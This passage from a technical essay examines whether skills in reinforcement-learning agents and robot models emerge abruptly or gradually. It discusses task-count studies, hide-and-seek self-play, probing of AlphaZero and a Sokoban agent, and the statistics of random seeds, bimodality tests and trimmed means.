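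The threshold varies, however. The transition was much smoother when the training images showed clothing instead of digits. Adding tasks lengthened the plateau at the start of training, and larger batches shortened it. When training stopped at 50,000 steps, runs with too many tasks for their batch size were still on the plateau. Final scores plotted against the number of tasks could therefore rise and then fall, with the fall due only to the limit on training steps.

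### An agent with two task pools

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained an agent called AdA to do something similar in a simulated 3D world. AdA gets several attempts at an unfamiliar task and remembers the earlier ones. For instance, it may have to discover which two objects combine into the one it needs. Its score is its reward on the last attempt, relative to the reward of an agent fine-tuned on the test tasks.

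The team compared a pool of 200 million training tasks (4,000 worlds times 50,000 games) with one of 25 billion (50,000 worlds times 500,000 games), using two network sizes. It ran one seed per setting because it had seen little variation between seeds. On 1,000 unseen tasks, agents trained on the larger pool scored higher, especially at the 20th percentile, which reflects the tasks where the agent does badly. The larger network gained more from the extra tasks.

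The paper's abstract reports scaling laws for several factors, including the richness of the task distribution. For the size of the task pool, the evidence is only two pool sizes per network, one 125 times as large as the other, and a straight line and a sudden step fit two points equally well. Any threshold might also lie far below both sizes. The smaller pool is 20,000 times as large as the set of 10,000 levels that closed the gap in Procgen, although a Procgen level and an AdA task are hardly comparable.

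### Robots that learn from reward

Recent claims of sudden change come mostly from robotics. Many of the robots run on vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. These models usually learn by imitation, which means they are trained to reproduce recorded actions. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained such a model further with reinforcement learning. A simulated arm had to pick up household objects. The training sets ranged from one task to 144, each with as many scenes per object as there were objects, and the team repeated the training on each set with three random seeds. The starting model succeeded on about 30% of attempts at the training tasks.

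Korniak and colleagues describe a "transition from forgetting to generalization" as the number of training tasks increases. Training on a single task made the robot worse at picking up unseen objects. With enough tasks, it became better than the starting model, by up to 39 percentage points on unseen objects and 58 on familiar objects in unseen scenes. The large gains required a critic, here a network that estimates the future reward of an action. Robots that only imitated their own successful attempts gained much less.

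In that transition, the difference from the original model's score changes from negative to positive. This doesn't require a steep rise, because any continuous curve that starts below that score and ends above it has to cross it, even if it climbs at a constant rate.

The results for single objects are better evidence of what drives the improvement. Under the method with the largest overall gains, performance on forks and knives improved substantially between one and four training tasks. At four tasks, every training set included spatulas, which need a similar grip. Under another method, performance on wine bottles rose from 24% to 44%, and most of the gain came with the 144-task set, which added soap dispensers and other bottle-like objects. A researcher who tested only wine bottles might report a threshold above 64 tasks, but adding the soap dispensers first might well have moved that threshold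 to a much smaller set.

The amount of data grew with the number of tasks. Each task contributed 200 episodes, so the robot trained on 200 episodes in the smallest set and 28,800 in the largest. The team found that more episodes per task helped little, so the amount of data is a less likely explanation for the results. The kind of variety also mattered. Training on 16 scenes with one object barely improved performance on unseen objects, while training on more objects improved performance on both unseen objects and unseen scenes.

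### Robots that learn by imitation

The best-known claim of emergence in robots concerns imitation learning without reward. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence tested whether a robot could learn from videos of people. They pretrained models on increasingly varied robot data, then fine-tuned each one with and without a few hours of human video per task. The video showed something missing from the robot data, such as sorting eggs by colour. They measured transfer as the score with human video minus the score without it.

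With the most varied pretraining, the results were:

| Task | Shown only in the human video | Without video | With video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spice rack | An unfamiliar kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Dresser | An unfamiliar bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

Kareer and colleagues tested six levels of pretraining: none, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the variety available for the target robots, and the full set plus data from other kinds of robot. Human video gave no benefit with no pretraining or at 25%, and clear gains at 75% and above. They conclude that transfer emerges past a "critical threshold". Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) likens it to emergence in language models, which the company calls "perhaps controversial".

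The data are stronger evidence that transfer rises than that it jumps at a threshold. The team ran 20 to 40 trials per experiment, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 8 to 11 percentage points. Transfer is the difference between two such rates, so comparing transfer at two levels involves four rates and doubles the standard error to 16 to 22 points. On a task scored as pass or fail, such as the spice rack, a rise of less than about 30 points between neighbouring levels could therefore be chance. Averaging over the four tasks would roughly halve the error, but the rise comes at different levels in different tasks. Transfer grew strongly between 50% and 75% for the spice rack, while the dresser showed no gain up to 50% and consistent gains only from 75% upward. The last level also adds new types of robot, which makes it different in kind from the others.

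Human video also does not seem to need robot pretraining in general to be useful. *EgoScale* (2026) reports that pretraining on large amounts of human data raised average task completion by over 55% compared with training from scratch. The threshold found at Physical Intelligence may apply only when a small amount of human video is added late in training.

*GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published by the company Generalist AI in November 2025, reports a "phase transition" as network size increases. GEN-0 also learned by predicting recorded actions, from 270,000 hours of manipulation data. A model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more training, while models with 6 and 7 billion continued to improve. The models were scored on their error in predicting the next action on a task withheld from training. The comparison includes no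 model between 1 and 6 billion parameters, so the change could be sharp or gradual.

When Generalist AI varied the amount of pretraining data instead, it found a smooth power law for the error after fine-tuning,

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $D$ is the number of recorded action sequences and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Each doubling of the data divides the error by the same factor, $2^{\alpha}$. The company also says that more pretraining improved results on all 16 of its groups of tasks. The same project thus reports a transition on one axis and steady improvement on another.

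The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) reports that performance "predictably increases" with the scale and diversity of pretraining, and it does not describe the gains as emergent. The robots learned by imitation from about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks. The team ran 1,800 real-world trials, usually 50 per task for each model, with evaluators blind to which model they were testing. It also ran more than 47,000 simulated trials. This is stronger evidence about average performance than 20 to 40 trials can provide, but the uncertainty estimates apply to particular trained models and leave out variation between training runs. The average may also hide jumps on single tasks.

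### Narrowing down a threshold

The number of tasks is convenient to vary when testing these claims because researchers can add tasks one at a time, whereas the search for a critical depth had to proceed in blocks of four layers. Suppose an agent fails on unseen mazes after training on 1,000 and succeeds after training on 10,000. A researcher can try about 3,200, the geometric midpoint, and then keep testing the midpoint of whichever half contains the change. Three steps narrow the tenfold range to a factor of about 1.3. With ten seeds per step, that takes 30 training runs, which is practical for small agents but not for a robot model that needs fresh pretraining every time.

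Of the studies above, only the one by Kirsch and colleagues tested closely spaced task counts with many seeds around a suspected threshold, and it trained classifiers. Nobody has yet shown an equally sharp threshold for an agent that learns from reward. The agent studies that tested several task counts suggest gradual change, while AdA compared only two task pools, which is too few to tell whether the change is gradual or sudden.

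A search of this kind should also use several random sets of tasks at each size, because in most of these experiments larger sets differ from smaller ones in content as well as number, as when only the largest set includes soap dispensers. If the jump comes at about 6,000 tasks in every random set, the number of tasks probably matters more than which tasks they are. If the jump comes at different sizes in different sets, it is more useful to ask which tasks the agent needed.

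## Sudden gains observed during training

Comparing finished agents doesn't show how their abilities developed, so researchers also record one agent's behaviour and score at successive checkpoints during training. Behaviour can change long before the score does. In a StarCraft battle studied in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), agents learned to move and attack early. By 2 million environment steps, they had explored several distinct strategies without ever reaching the goal, while agents trained with a rival algorithm still behaved essentially at random.

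### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

The classic example is OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), in which one to three hiders and one to three seekers share a simulated play area with random walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents can move, grab an object, or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 time steps. During the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns a reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, hiders get 1 for each step in which all of them are out of sight and −1 for each step in which a seeker sees any of them. Seekers get the opposite reward. Agents lose 10 points for leaving the play area, but no part of the reward depends on boxes or ramps.

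The agents learned by self-play, so their opponents improved along with them. Six strategies appeared in turn:

| Strategy | Team | Millions of games played |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Building a fort from locked boxes | Hiders | About 25 |
| Climbing into the fort with a ramp | Seekers | About 100 |
| Locking the ramps far from the fort | Hiders | About 110 |
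| "Surfing" to the fort on top of a box | Seekers | 380 |
| Locking all the boxes before building | Hiders | After surfing |

Surfing relies on a quirk of the simulator that lets an agent move itself even when its feet are off the ground. If the agent is holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. Seekers dragged a box to a locked ramp, climbed from the ramp onto the box, and rode it to the fort. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage, so they did not predict surfing, which was also a new kind of strategy. It appeared after about 270 million games without a new strategy. A team that stopped training at 300 million games would have reported only four strategies, with no sign that another would follow.

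The order in which strategies appear depends largely on the rules of the game. Seekers have no fort to climb into until hiders build one, and hiders gain nothing by locking ramps until seekers use them. A second run should therefore produce much the same order, even if the timing differs. The timing also depends heavily on how the agents learn. In a recorded run from *AgentGarten* (2026), agents that keep playbooks started with empty ones and played several rounds of only five games each. They too blocked an entrance with a movable panel and carried a ramp to a wall to climb over it.

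### Reward when both teams learn

One team's reward is the other team's loss, so a hider's reward can fall because the hiders got worse or because the seekers got better. Some invented numbers for the share of time that the hiders stay hidden show the problem:

| | Seekers who cannot use ramps | Seekers who can |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders who build forts | 80% | 30% |
| Hiders who also lock the ramps | 80% | 80% |

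If the hiders stay hidden for a share $h$ of the time, their average reward per step is $2h - 1$. This reward falls from 0.6 to −0.4 when the seekers learn to use ramps, then returns to 0.6 when the hiders learn to lock them. Both teams now have a new skill, but the reward is the same as before. If both changes happened between two neighbouring checkpoints, the learning curve would be flat between them.

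In the real experiment, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered how to defend against surfing. Baker and colleagues think teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box. Elo ratings from matches against saved copies of earlier opponents would show more reliably whether a team had improved, but a higher rating can come from either a new strategy or better execution of an old one.

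For this reason the team also tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked, both during preparation and over the whole game. When hiders learned to build forts, they moved and locked many more boxes during preparation. When seekers learned to use ramps, the ramps moved more in the main part of the game. These statistics help show when a strategy emerged once someone has noticed it, but they are less useful for finding one, since surfing caused only a slight increase in box movement and distance alone does not show where a box went.

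The timings in the table are approximate. It places ramp defence at about 110 million games, but in a comparison of batch sizes, training with the same default settings took 132.3 million games to reach that stage.

### Settings that stop the progression

The batch size is the amount of experience used in each update of the network. The default was 64,000 chunks of ten consecutive steps. With half that, the agents needed only slightly more games to reach ramp defence, although training took longer. With 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, training never converged.

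This looks like a threshold between batch sizes of 16,000 and 32,000. One plausible reason is that small batches give a noisy estimate of which actions helped, and few action sequences in this game lead to a useful fort or a successful climb. Smaller batches might still have worked with a different learning rate. Detecting this dependence on batch size required training separate agents, because it was not visible in the checkpoints of the default run.

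Changes to the environment also cut the progression short. With random walls, all six strategies appeared even when each team had one agent and the number and shape of the boxes were fixed. Without walls, teams of one to three agents reached four stages, while teams of one reached only two. The agents also never got beyond ramp use on the same compute budget when the critic, which estimates future reward, could see only what the agents saw rather than the whole play area.

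### New strategies and transferable skills

Baker and colleagues tested whether a new strategy reflected a general ability or only worked in this game. They took a policy from each of the six phases and trained it further on five other tasks with the same kinds of objects, using three seeds.

In the lock and return task, the agent has to find a box among six rooms, lock it, and go back to where it started. Performance improved with every phase, and the policy from phase six did 20% better than the one from phase one. This suggests that the agents' memory and navigation improved over training. But later policies had also trained for longer, so the result doesn't show that the new strategies caused the improvement. A fairer test would compare two checkpoints from the long stretch between ramp defence and surfing, when the strategy stayed the same. If performance rose as much there, the new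 strategies would probably not be the cause.

The results were more surprising on the manipulation tasks, where the agent had to put boxes on marked spots or build a shelter around a cylinder. These tasks seem close to building a fort, yet the policy from phase one, before any tool use, did about as well as the later ones. The team suspects that the agents' skills were too entangled with the rest of the network to be easily reused. The tests measure how well a policy learns a new task with further training, so they do not reveal skills that the network cannot readily adapt.

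One ability disappeared during training. In the counting task, the agent watches six boxes slide left or right until a wall hides them, and is tested on how many went each way. The phase-one policy did far better than the policies from every later phase. A learning curve for hide-and-seek would not have shown this loss.

The counting test also differed from the others because the researchers froze the agent's network and trained only a small classifier to read the answer from its memory. This technique, called probing, can show when a network changed internally, even if it has no output that would obviously reveal the change.

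### Reading chess concepts from AlphaZero

The most detailed use of probing over training is a study of AlphaZero, the self-play algorithm behind the Hex results, which learned chess without seeing a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined its network without the search that normally helps it choose moves. For a given chess position, the activity of one layer of the network is a list of numbers $z$. A probe tries to predict a human concept $c$, such as which side has the more valuable pieces, from a weighted sum of these numbers:

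$$\hat{c} = w \cdot z + b$$

The team fitted the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested the probe on 30,000 others. For concepts with a numerical value, the score is $r^2$, the share of the variation that the probe predicts. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing gets 0 and an accuracy of 80% gets 0.6. The team trained new probes for every layer and every checkpoint but never changed the network.

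A chess position already determines the answer to a question such as "can White take the queen?" A probe measures whether the network has computed that answer in a form that a weighted sum of its activations can recover. To check that the probe was not computing the answer itself, McGrath and colleagues also applied it to the raw board and to an untrained network. It did poorly on both for many concepts, so the later improvement on those concepts came from training.

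Many concepts were hard to read from the network until about 32,000 of the 1 million training steps, after which probe scores rose steeply over the early layers. The team also tested which concepts best predicted the network's own evaluation of a position. Material, the total value of the pieces, began to matter by 2,000 steps, and most of its influence developed between 10,000 and 30,000. King safety, threats and piece mobility had no detectable influence until after 8,000 steps, and it grew substantially only from 32,000. The relative values of the pieces settled near those in chess textbooks after 128,000 steps.

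### How abruptly the openings changed

For the first 25,000 steps, the network gave all 20 possible first moves roughly equal probability. It then adopted 1. e4, which advances the king's pawn two squares, within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the combined probability of four common replies to this move rose from about 20% to 80%.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network had to learn about material and mobility before it could recognise good openings. The order of events is consistent with this, but many things improved during the same period, so any two of them would appear linked. Chen and colleagues tested a link of this kind in BERT by suppressing the earlier change, but McGrath and colleagues did not run such a test.

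The change looks less abrupt on a logarithmic time axis. The window from 25,000 to 60,000 steps is 3.5% of training, but it takes up about an eighth of the width of a logarithmic axis from 1,000 to 1 million steps. The probability of a move also follows an S-shaped curve as the network's preference for it grows. Suppose one of 20 moves has a preference score $s$ and the other 19 have a score of 0. The network then plays that move with probability $e^s/(e^s + 19)$. As $s$ rises steadily from 0 to 2, 4 and 6, the probability goes from 5% to 28%, 74% and 96%. A steady change in the network can therefore produce a fairly steep change in its choice of opening. McGrath and colleagues compare the change to "phase transition"-like shifts in language models, again in the loose sense.

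Games between checkpoints provide a separate measure. The network from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the one from step 16,000, an Elo gain of at least 600 points (with 95% confidence). With draws counted as half, the 64,000-step network scored 89% against the 32,000-step one, a gain of about 360 points. For the 128,000-step network against the 64,000-step one, the paper lists 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses. That is a score of 77.5% over the 80 games listed, or a gain of about 215 points. The gains shrank with each doubling of training, and the largest came just before or during the period when many concepts became readable.

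Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied these games before he saw the other results. He judged that the 16,000-step network evaluated material only crudely, while the 32,000-step network evaluated it soundly. He attributed the later gains mainly to better handling of king safety and attack. His assessment matches the probing results, which makes it less likely that the sequence is an artefact of probing.

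However, an agent's style can change without a jump in strength. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how AlphaGo Zero, a related system for the board game Go, improved smoothly while favouring different corner openings at different stages of training.

A falling probe score can mean that the network has moved beyond the human version of a concept. Probes of AlphaZero's activity predicted the "threats" score of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, more accurately at first, then less accurately as AlphaZero grew stronger. A network also may not use a concept that probes can read from its activity. Probes could read Stockfish's "imbalance" score from AlphaZero's early layers, but it had almost no influence on the network's evaluation and was no longer readable at the last layer before the outputs.

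A single training run is not enough to show which moves AlphaZero will come to prefer. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black has two replies that experts consider about equally good. Of four AlphaZero runs, two ended up giving one reply probabilities of 89% and 93%, and the other two gave the alternative 86% and 89%. In one run, the preference formed quickly at around 100,000 steps. Someone who had followed only that run might have concluded that AlphaZero had discovered the better move, even though runs with other seeds came to prefer the alternative. The study also followed a network of only one size, so it doesn't show whether a smaller one would have learned the same concepts.

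### Plans in a puzzle-solving agent

Researchers can test whether a network uses what a probe finds by altering the network's activity and watching what the agent does. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent had no built-in model of the game to plan with, and the paper tested whether it had learned to plan anyway.

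For each square of the grid, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, its network had 15 extra rounds of computation and the predicted routes became more accurate.

Bush and colleagues then intervened on the network's activity in 200 puzzles designed so that the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never steps here" along the short route, and a pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. The agent then solved the puzzle by the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with only 28–34% when the patterns came from untrained probes.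 Similar changes to the planned route of a box worked in 56–81% of cases, compared with 4–32% for untrained probes. This is good evidence that the planned routes guide the agent's behaviour, which the chess probes could not establish.

To find out when the ability emerged, the team examined checkpoints every million steps over the first 50 million of a 250-million-step run. At each checkpoint, it measured how well probes could read the agent's plans and how many extra puzzles, out of 1,000, the agent solved if it first stood still for five steps. The two measures rose together early in training. Part of the rise in probe scores might have occurred simply because an agent's future moves become easier to predict as it stops acting at random. But the agent's ability to improve a plan while standing still also appeared early, at about the same time as the benefit in puzzles solved. This improvement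 is harder to explain by predictability alone, because it is measured by comparing predictions of the same behaviour before and after the extra computation.

The change came early but was not clearly sudden. Probe scores were still somewhat below their final level after 50 million steps, so the plans kept improving slowly for much of the run.

Another result shows that failing a test does not prove an agent lacks an ability. In a different set of 200 puzzles, pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. With the same parameters, the fully trained agent solved none of these puzzles when it had to move immediately, but the vast majority when it could first stand still for a few steps. If a researcher had tested an earlier checkpoint without the pause and a later one with it, the score could have jumped from zero even if the agent had learned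 nothing in between.

The interventions used only the fully trained agent. Repeating them on checkpoints from the first 50 million steps would show whether the plans began to guide behaviour as soon as the probes could detect them, or only later.

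## Repeated runs with different seeds

Two of four AlphaZero runs came to prefer one reply in the Ruy Lopez and two preferred another, so a study of a single run would have missed one of those preferences. Researchers usually address this problem by training several agents and averaging their scores, but the average curve can have a shape that no individual run has. Averaging can therefore hide a jump, and relying on a single run can make a jump appear that is specific to that run.

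### Steps that average to a ramp

Suppose ten runs of the maze agent each switch from never reaching the goal to always reaching it, the first after 1 million steps, the second after 2 million, and so on up to 10 million. The success rate averaged across runs then rises by 10 percentage points every million steps, which looks like gradual learning even though each run improved suddenly.

Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, trace psychologists' warnings about this problem back to the 1930s and argue that averaging over animals is one reason neuroscientists think of learning from reward as gradual. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* describes the same effect in tasks where people have to discover a rule. If they discover it at different times, the average at each stage mixes people who have the rule with people who don't.

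Moore and Kuchibhotla suggest lining the curves up at the point where each one crosses a chosen score before averaging them. In the maze example, this recovers a single sharp step. However, it can produce a step from noise. Suppose an agent's true success rate stays at 40% and each checkpoint gets only ten test episodes. Sooner or later, it will succeed in at least seven of the ten by luck. Curves aligned at that checkpoint will show a peak of at least 70%, even though the agent never improved. Researchers can avoid this by using one set of test episodes to find the crossing and another to draw the curve.

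Training only one network per size can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose every run scores either 0 or 1, and the share of successful runs is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five network sizes. The average score rises steadily, by 0.2 per size, while the most common outcome changes from failure to success around the middle size. A researcher who trains one network per size has a 57% chance of seeing a clean threshold, with failures up to some size and successes from then on, and that threshold could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. In another 41% of cases, the score drops at least once as size increases.

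### Hundreds of networks of each size

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this second pattern in real networks. They trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer, and trained 200 networks of each size with different seeds.

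At many sizes, the networks' accuracy on the longer numbers formed two clusters, one low and one high. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the average score, the share of networks scoring above 20%, and the average score among those networks all rose gradually over the same range of sizes.

The distribution changed abruptly only once, among the smallest networks. With eight heads per layer, a cluster of successful runs first appeared at three layers, and with six layers, it first appeared at two heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most networks succeeded only at larger sizes, so a study with one network per size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

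Even 200 runs leave some doubt about the minimum network size, because if all 200 fail, the true success rate could still be up to about 1.5%. Five runs leave much more doubt, because at a size where 10% of networks succeed, all five will fail 59% of the time.

Exact accuracy is a pass/fail score, which can create jumps, so the team also used the loss. For each addition, they took the largest loss on any token of the answer, given the correct tokens before it, and averaged this over the test set. This score is continuous and doesn't exaggerate differences in loss. If two networks' largest losses on an addition differ by 1, their losses on at least one token must differ by at least 1. The networks still formed two clusters when measured this way.

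In a counting task with 250 seeds per network size, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks got wider. Average accuracy among successful networks rose throughout, so the dip came from a smaller share of networks succeeding. When a score falls with size, as Elo did in Oware, it helps to check whether the successful runs got worse or became rarer.

The same task shows how arbitrary a single scaling curve can be. The team picked out the seed whose curve jumped most abruptly, by a measure called breakthroughness, and the seed whose curve rose most steadily, closest to a straight line. But sharing a seed number does not meaningfully connect networks of different sizes, so each curve is a series of separate draws.

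Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They report 80 models per setting, although an appendix lists 20 for the mixtures used with the larger model.

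When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10%, they split into a cluster near zero and another at 25% or more. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or better. The larger models already did so at 10%. Guessing gives 25%, so the clusters mainly separate models that answer in the required format from models that don't. The models shared nearly all their starting parameters, so they may have varied less than models trained from scratch would.

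The share of runs that succeed can also change abruptly. In a third set of experiments, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from training data that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Average accuracy on sentences that distinguish the two rules jumped from near 0 to 80% at one mixture of training data, where the runs again formed two clusters. Intermediate mixtures might have shown a more gradual change, but the average evidently does not always change as smoothly as it did in the addition task.

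These are all language-type models rather than agents, but the same design works for agents. A researcher can train many agents at each size, plot every final score, and see whether the good runs improve with size or more runs become good. If anything, I expect agents' scores to split into high and low groups more readily, because exploration and learning affect each other.

### Testing for two clusters

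Twenty results from a distribution with one peak can easily look like two clusters, so Zhao and colleagues checked for this with Hartigan's dip test. The test uses a curve that shows, for each score, the share of runs at or below it. With one peak, the curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. With two clusters, the curve climbs, levels off in the gap between them, and climbs again.

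The dip is the largest vertical distance between the observed curve and the closest curve with the one-peak shape. It can't exceed 0.25, which it reaches when half the runs share one score and half share another. The p-value is the probability of a dip at least as large as the observed one if the true distribution has one peak. For the loss of the smaller Qwen models at 10% MMLU, the p-value was below 0.001.

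The test is much less useful with few runs. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports ten training runs of a computer-use agent, with four results near 0.09 and six near 0.80. Even with this wide gap, the p-value was 0.07. The paper calls this a rejection of the one-peak hypothesis, but it doesn't meet the usual cutoff of 0.05. A separate comparison of statistical models did favour two clusters.

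*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of environments for agents with partly conflicting interests, uses a stricter rule. The paper claims two clusters of returns only if the dip test gives a p-value below 0.05. Three related algorithms, each run 16 times, seemed to have two clusters. Their p-values were 0.0036, 0.0050 and 0.349, so the paper claims two clusters for the first two algorithms and calls the third's returns "high-variance unimodal".

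The rule is a sensible guard against seeing patterns in noise, but a high p-value doesn't show that there is only one peak. The test is especially weak at detecting clusters of unequal size. If 3 of 16 runs form a tight cluster, the dip is at most about 0.09, and the third algorithm's dip of 0.088 was far from significant, so the test would probably miss such a cluster. In the two positive results, the clusters may reflect the rewards rather than the seeds, because the team pooled agents trained with different reward functions to reach 16 runs.

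### Agents that learn everything or nothing

*Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (O'Keeffe, 2026) gives a clearer example of an agent whose results split by seed. The agent solves equations by choosing algebraic steps, such as subtracting a term from both sides, and gets a reward for simplifying the equation. On a benchmark with 10,000 training equations, runs within each training setup differed only in their seed. Every run ended up solving either at most 10% of the held-out equations or between 27% and 91%.

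The runs also differed in what they had learned. Successful runs solved a mixture of equation types during training, while at least 85% of the stalled runs' solutions came from the type that was easiest in training. On new equations, the stalled agents tended to repeat the same one or two steps. This suggests that the two groups behave in qualitatively different ways, which the scores alone would not establish.

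*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent collection of runs. The researchers trained small language models on text games in which a familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, usually works, but occasionally the chest has changed and only another tool will open it. A good player tries the key twice and then switches tools. The researchers controlled how often the models saw such a switch before reinforcement learning began.

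In one experiment with 210 runs, the agent learned to switch to an alternative tool for none of the nine kinds of obstacle in 138 runs, for all nine in 53, and for some but not all in 19. A kind of obstacle counted as learned if the probability of switching rose by more than 5 percentage points, so the measure is partly pass/fail. Still, successes on one kind of obstacle evidently helped with the others. In one run, the probability of switching rose by 93 percentage points for an obstacle on which the agent had never tried the alternative tool during reinforcement learning.

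The team could estimate the chance of success before training. With GRPO, a group of attempts can teach the model to switch only if at least one of them switches and wins. The expected number of such groups predicted the share of runs that would take off:

| Expected groups with a winning switch | Share of runs that take off |
|---|---|
| About 10 | 10% |
| About 35 | 50% |
| About 80 | 90% |

The thresholds are specific to this game and training method, but the count shows how a smooth change in opportunity can produce abrupt results in single runs. It also explains why some skills that agents seemed unable to learn only required a larger budget. No run learned a particularly rare switch on the original budget, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times as much.

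A failed run may still succeed with more training. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues continued training from runs that had not taken off, 21 of 30 then did. Final scores can therefore form two clusters because some runs learn later than others. All ten maze runs learned the task by 10 million steps, but stopping them at 3.5 million would have left three perfect agents and seven useless ones. Researchers should continue training some of the failed runs before concluding that these agents cannot learn the task.

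### How many seeds are enough

Most agent studies have far too few runs to see such patterns. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that 3 to 10 runs per task were usual, largely because of the compute required. Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games can take over 1,000 GPU-days. The team ran five algorithms 100 times each on a set of 26 games that required less compute, and found that estimating median scores reliably would take 50 to 100 runs.

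Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, show that small samples can miss less common outcomes. They trained 1,000 agents with DQN, a standard algorithm, on Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The most likely return was about −450, but a smaller group of agents got about −250, and the average of −425 was typical of neither. In another task, about 5% of DQN agents did very badly, and a study with ten runs has a 60% chance of missing all of them.

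Error bars offer limited protection against drawing wrong conclusions from a few seeds. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured the 95% confidence interval around the average score in eight environments. Its half-width fell from about 90% of the average with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. If runs fall into two clusters, though, the interval can be narrow because all the seeds landed in the same one.

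The number of seeds needed depends on the difference $\Delta$ that a researcher wants to detect and the standard deviation $\sigma$ between seeds. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, arrives at about 100 seeds per group for a gain of 2 percentage points and 16 for a gain of 5. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 5 points. When half of the runs score 0 and half score 1, it is 50 points. To distinguish success shares of 50% and 70%, two neighbouring sizes in the earlier example, a researcher needs about 90 runs of each size. Showing that the share rises gradually is therefore much more expensive than showing that it rises.

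Extra test episodes can't replace extra seeds. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates variation between training seeds from variation between test maps and between repeated evaluations on the same map. A thousand test episodes might measure one maze agent's success rate very precisely, but they don't show how an agent trained with another seed will perform.

### How trimming steepens a curve

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest, so a few extreme runs affect the score less. They pair it with a bootstrap interval. A computer repeatedly resamples the observed runs, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score each time. The interval spans the middle 95% of these scores.

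For a single task with all-or-nothing outcomes, the interquartile mean has a side effect. Let $q$ be the share of successful runs. If $q$ is between 0.25 and 0.75, the discarded lower quarter contains only failures and the discarded upper quarter only successes. The remaining half of the runs contains the other successes, a share $q - 0.25$ of the original total, so the interquartile mean is

$$\frac{q - 0.25}{0.5}$$

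It is 0 for any smaller $q$ and 1 for any larger one. In between, it rises twice as steeply as the ordinary average, which equals $q$. For the five network sizes in the earlier example, the results are:

| Ordinary average | Most common outcome | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Failure | 0 |
| 0.3 | Failure | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | Tie | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | Success | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | Success | 1 |

The mean rises in four equal steps of 0.2, but 80% of the interquartile mean's rise occurs in the middle two steps, which could easily look like a threshold.

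*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) drops the best two and worst two of nine seeds, partly because returns are sometimes bimodal. With all-or-nothing outcomes, two successes out of nine would give a score of 0 and seven would give a score of 1. This trimming is therefore a poor way to look for a jump, though it may be fine for comparing typical performance.

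Agarwal and colleagues designed the interquartile mean for sets of tasks, pooling the runs from all tasks before trimming. Patterson and colleagues agree that it is most useful there, because very easy and impossible games can otherwise dominate the result. They warn that trimming on a single task can remove the failures a researcher needs to know about.

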